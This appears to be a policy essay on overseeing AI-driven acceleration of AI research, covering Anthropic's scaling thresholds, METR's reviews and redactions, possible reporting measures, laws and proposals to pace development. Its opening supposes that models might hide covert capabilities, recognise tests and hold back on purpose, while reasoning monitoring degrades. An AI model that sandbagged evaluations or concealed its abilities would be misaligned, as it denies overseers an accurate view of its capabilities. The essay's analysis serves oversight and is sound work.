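Some capability growth could go unnoticed even by the developer. Models that reason at length write down their intermediate steps, and developers read these to see how a model reached its answer and whether it recognised that it was being tested. AISI warned in May 2026 that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. In December it reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When such a model gets a low score,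 the developer has less evidence of whether it could not do the task or held back.

Anthropic argues that its models probably don't have strong "covert capabilities", because in tests they reason poorly without writing things down and are bad at disguising what they do. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in the tests, so poor performance is less reassuring than it looks. This objection gets stronger as models get better at recognising tests.

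### Why the growth leaves few outward signs

AI experiments are easier to hide than physical research. An underground nuclear explosion registers on seismometers in other countries, a drug trial needs patients and doctors, and a new kind of chip needs a factory with hundreds of suppliers. An AI experiment runs on computers that are already in use, and from outside, a data centre looks much the same whether it is being used to test a new training method or to answer customers' questions.

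Even when capability growth goes unmonitored, outsiders can estimate roughly how much computation a company could do, because chips have to be bought and shipped, data centres are visible from the air, and power companies know how much electricity they supply. A sudden jump in that capacity would be hard to miss. But this evidence doesn't show how the company divides the computation between customers, experiments and training.

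Monitoring chips and electricity use is least useful for detecting self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no extra compute. Suppose two companies have the same chips and use the same electricity for a year. One improves its algorithmic efficiency threefold and the other tenfold. The second company then has more than three times the effective compute of the first, although its buildings and power bill have not changed. A company whose progress depended on adding more chips would be fairly easy to track.

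Compute use is much more informative inside the company, where records show how many experiments it ran, how large they were and how much inference its AI researchers used. A sharp rise in the share of compute going to AI researchers would be an early sign of automation, like the hundredfold rise in coding inference that OpenAI reported in July. But the records are only useful if somebody reads them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

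### Anthropic's early warning

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more dangerous. AI meets the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or if automating research has doubled the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up.

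Anthropic treats a doubling as a possible early warning of a far larger danger, an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of twelvefold a year, a scale-up that large would take about three to nine years.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's case twice. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a whole field. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

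By August, that possibility had become the main question. In its next risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

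METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

More careful measurement might not have shown whether the threshold of 2 had been crossed. METR estimated that the overall pace by October was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.1 and 2.5 times the earlier rate, and the threshold is well inside that range. A company that waits until it is confident of having crossed such a line will probably report the crossing too late for it to serve as an early warning. It would be safer to treat a plausible crossing as a crossing, though this would cause some false alarms.

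Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold matters because the company planned to have four safeguards in place by then. It would complete ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. It would assess its models' alignment systematically, using methods that examine their internal workings. Its own testers would become better at finding ways around its safeguards than everyone in its public bounty programmes combined. Finally, it would keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". This last measure addresses growth that the developer fails to notice. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is not close to completing all four, and that they would not be enough anyway.

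He also takes the thresholds "seriously" but not "literally", since Anthropic has reworded them before. If a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect a company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model seemed dangerous but stayed below the threshold, he would expect the company to act as though it had crossed. This fairly describes how companies use thresholds, but it means outsiders have to trust the company's judgment in both cases. Setting thresholds in advance was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

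### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

The same acceleration could cross one company's threshold but not another's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. Doubling the pace of progress would fall well short of that fivefold speed-up.

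The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has separate levels for automation, meaning AI that can do all the work of a research team at a comparable cost, and acceleration, meaning AI that has substantially sped up AI progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. It put the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at roughly 31%. This forecast is about what Google DeepMind will announce, which may differ from what its models can do.

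Anthropic's threshold of a doubling is more sensitive than OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up. It is also numerical, so an outsider with access can dispute whether it has been met, as METR did. OpenAI's "High" level would be easier to reach but harder to check, because people can disagree about how much a very capable assistant is worth.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR's table of the evidence it could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, all of which a reader would want to see when judging whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that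 the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and said that readers now had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

The reason for the redactions is plausible, because if a company has found a training method that makes its models improve faster, publishing it would help competitors speed up too, including less careful ones. Secrecy also benefits the company by protecting its lead. An outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a rival, and METR can't give examples.

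The number of redactions alone is a poor measure of secrecy, though, because an evaluator who sees more has more that can be redacted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, even though it was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. But its three METR reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the METR team that lost most of its best evidence had spent eleven weeks inside the company.

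One possible compromise is for a government agency with suitable security to read the unredacted version and confirm that METR's conclusions follow from it, without publishing any training methods. This would help governments more than the public, who would have to trust two organisations instead of one.

### What developers could measure and report

Experts at the CSET workshop agreed that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. Almost all of it comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. The experts also warned that better data might not settle the argument, because people who disagree about how AI research works would interpret the data differently. For example, people who think coding is the bottleneck would see a rise in AI-written code as the start of an explosion, while those who think experiments are the bottleneck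 would see it as a convenience.

The most useful numbers are therefore those on which the two sides make different predictions, such as the share of research spending that goes to inference. By Cunningham and colleagues' budget method, self-improvement would be far too weak to sustain itself if that share were 10%, but could come close to sustaining itself if it were 50%. Publishing the share every quarter would narrow the dispute considerably.

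At least one company or research group has already made a version of most of the measurements below.

| What a developer could report | What it would help to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The date each model became available to most staff | How far internal models are ahead of public ones | Leaves out how staff use the model |
| Shares of research compute going to inference, experiments and final training runs | How much of the research AI is doing | Companies regard the figures as commercially sensitive |
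| Efficiency gains at a fixed amount of training compute | Whether progress would continue without more chips | Someone has to keep training models at an old scale |
| Time that staff need for a fixed research task with the newest model and an older one | How much each new model speeds up research | Tasks with a clear score are not typical of research |
| Share of past internal research problems that a model can diagnose | Research ability that general benchmarks miss | Outsiders cannot check the problems |

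METR already used the first of these dates at Anthropic to place a model the company never released on the same timeline as its public ones. The date reveals nothing about how the model works, so there seems to be no good reason to keep it secret afterward. Compute is a harder case. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish. A rival that learned the compute shares might guess the company's strategy, though it still would not know the methods. Companies could give these figures to a regulator in confidence or publish them after a delay. But AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, and a delay that is harmless today might not be harmless if progress were twice as fast.

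When a measurement triggers burdensome duties, a company has a reason to keep it low. It could count research inference as customer support, or describe a new model as an update to an old one. Several measurements are harder to manipulate than one, particularly if an outsider can compare them with the company's records.

### Duties to report internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that apply to models before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, the largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state learns what the company concluded about the risk, but not necessarily how capable the internal models are or how fast they are improving. A company that produced a new model every two months could also have started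 on the next one before the summary arrived.

European law has a different gap. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers companies' internal testing. If they are right, much of the work in which AI improves AI would be exempt.

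Any such law also has to specify which companies it covers. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that an American law should apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A threshold based on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, training an equally capable model in two years will take about a ninth of the operations it takes today, and if efficiency grows tenfold every year, it will take a hundredth. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, though the law would then depend on capability measurements that are currently very uncertain.

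Others prefer to start with voluntary practice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AI progress has outpaced several oversight practices and that risks now emerge during development itself. AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements and hopes to work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards. This is probably the quickest way to learn which measurements work, but it gives the least protection against a company that would rather not take part.

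### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see capability growth before a model is released, without relying on what the company chooses to write down. METR tried this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside their businesses.

Anthropic went further in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) describes the terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to veto their publications, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model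 architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison and argues that METR is too close to the company, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict then reviewed the person's work. METR also said that its willingness to criticise redactions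 could affect its future access.

SE Gyges is right that METR lacks the legal authority of a bank inspector, since it can only publish its findings. Its record on independence is so far better than the objection suggests, because it publicly contradicted Anthropic about the threshold, which embarrassed the company. Delay may be the larger problem. METR published its finding about the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned. If those models had been dangerous, the finding would have come too late to keep them out of the company's research.

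### Proposals to slow the pace

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026) counts over 1,300 signatories. They state that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. They ask the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination, not to slow it down now. The signatories know the work firsthand, but they may overestimate how close their own companies are to full automation.

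Coordination of this kind needs monitoring even more than safety evaluations do. A country or company that slows down has to know that its rivals have slowed down too, and it can't learn this by counting their chips if better algorithms are driving the progress. Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, make 23 recommendations that they call "low-regret", meaning they would be worth adopting even if automation turned out to be slow. Anthropic and other companies have so far agreed to something more modest, signing a White House accord in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

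In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more specific way to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. No law requires this wait. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants legislation to require the wait, along with compulsory risk assessments, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training.

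Such a wait would directly limit the feedback loop. Even if training took no time, a company could use at most four to six new generations of much stronger models a year. By Burtsev's argument about delays, a small lead with a reproduction number of 1.5 could grow at most 5- to 11-fold in a year, however fast the AI researchers worked. The wait would also give evaluators time to finish before the model started influencing its successor.

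It is hard to decide what counts as a much stronger model. A company could introduce ten slightly better models without triggering the wait, or improve the scaffold around an old model, as AIDE² did. Model 2 was only slightly ahead on a general index but clearly ahead on research problems, so the choice of test could decide whether the rule applied. Someone outside the company would also have to know the day staff first used the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected on political grounds, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

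At the beginning of December, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement alone would not cover a model like Model 2, which Anthropic used without releasing.

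The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to dealing with unmonitored growth. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, with legal authority that METR does not have, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If AI companies were progressing at twice their earlier pace, they would make as much progress in those 18 months as they previously made in three years.
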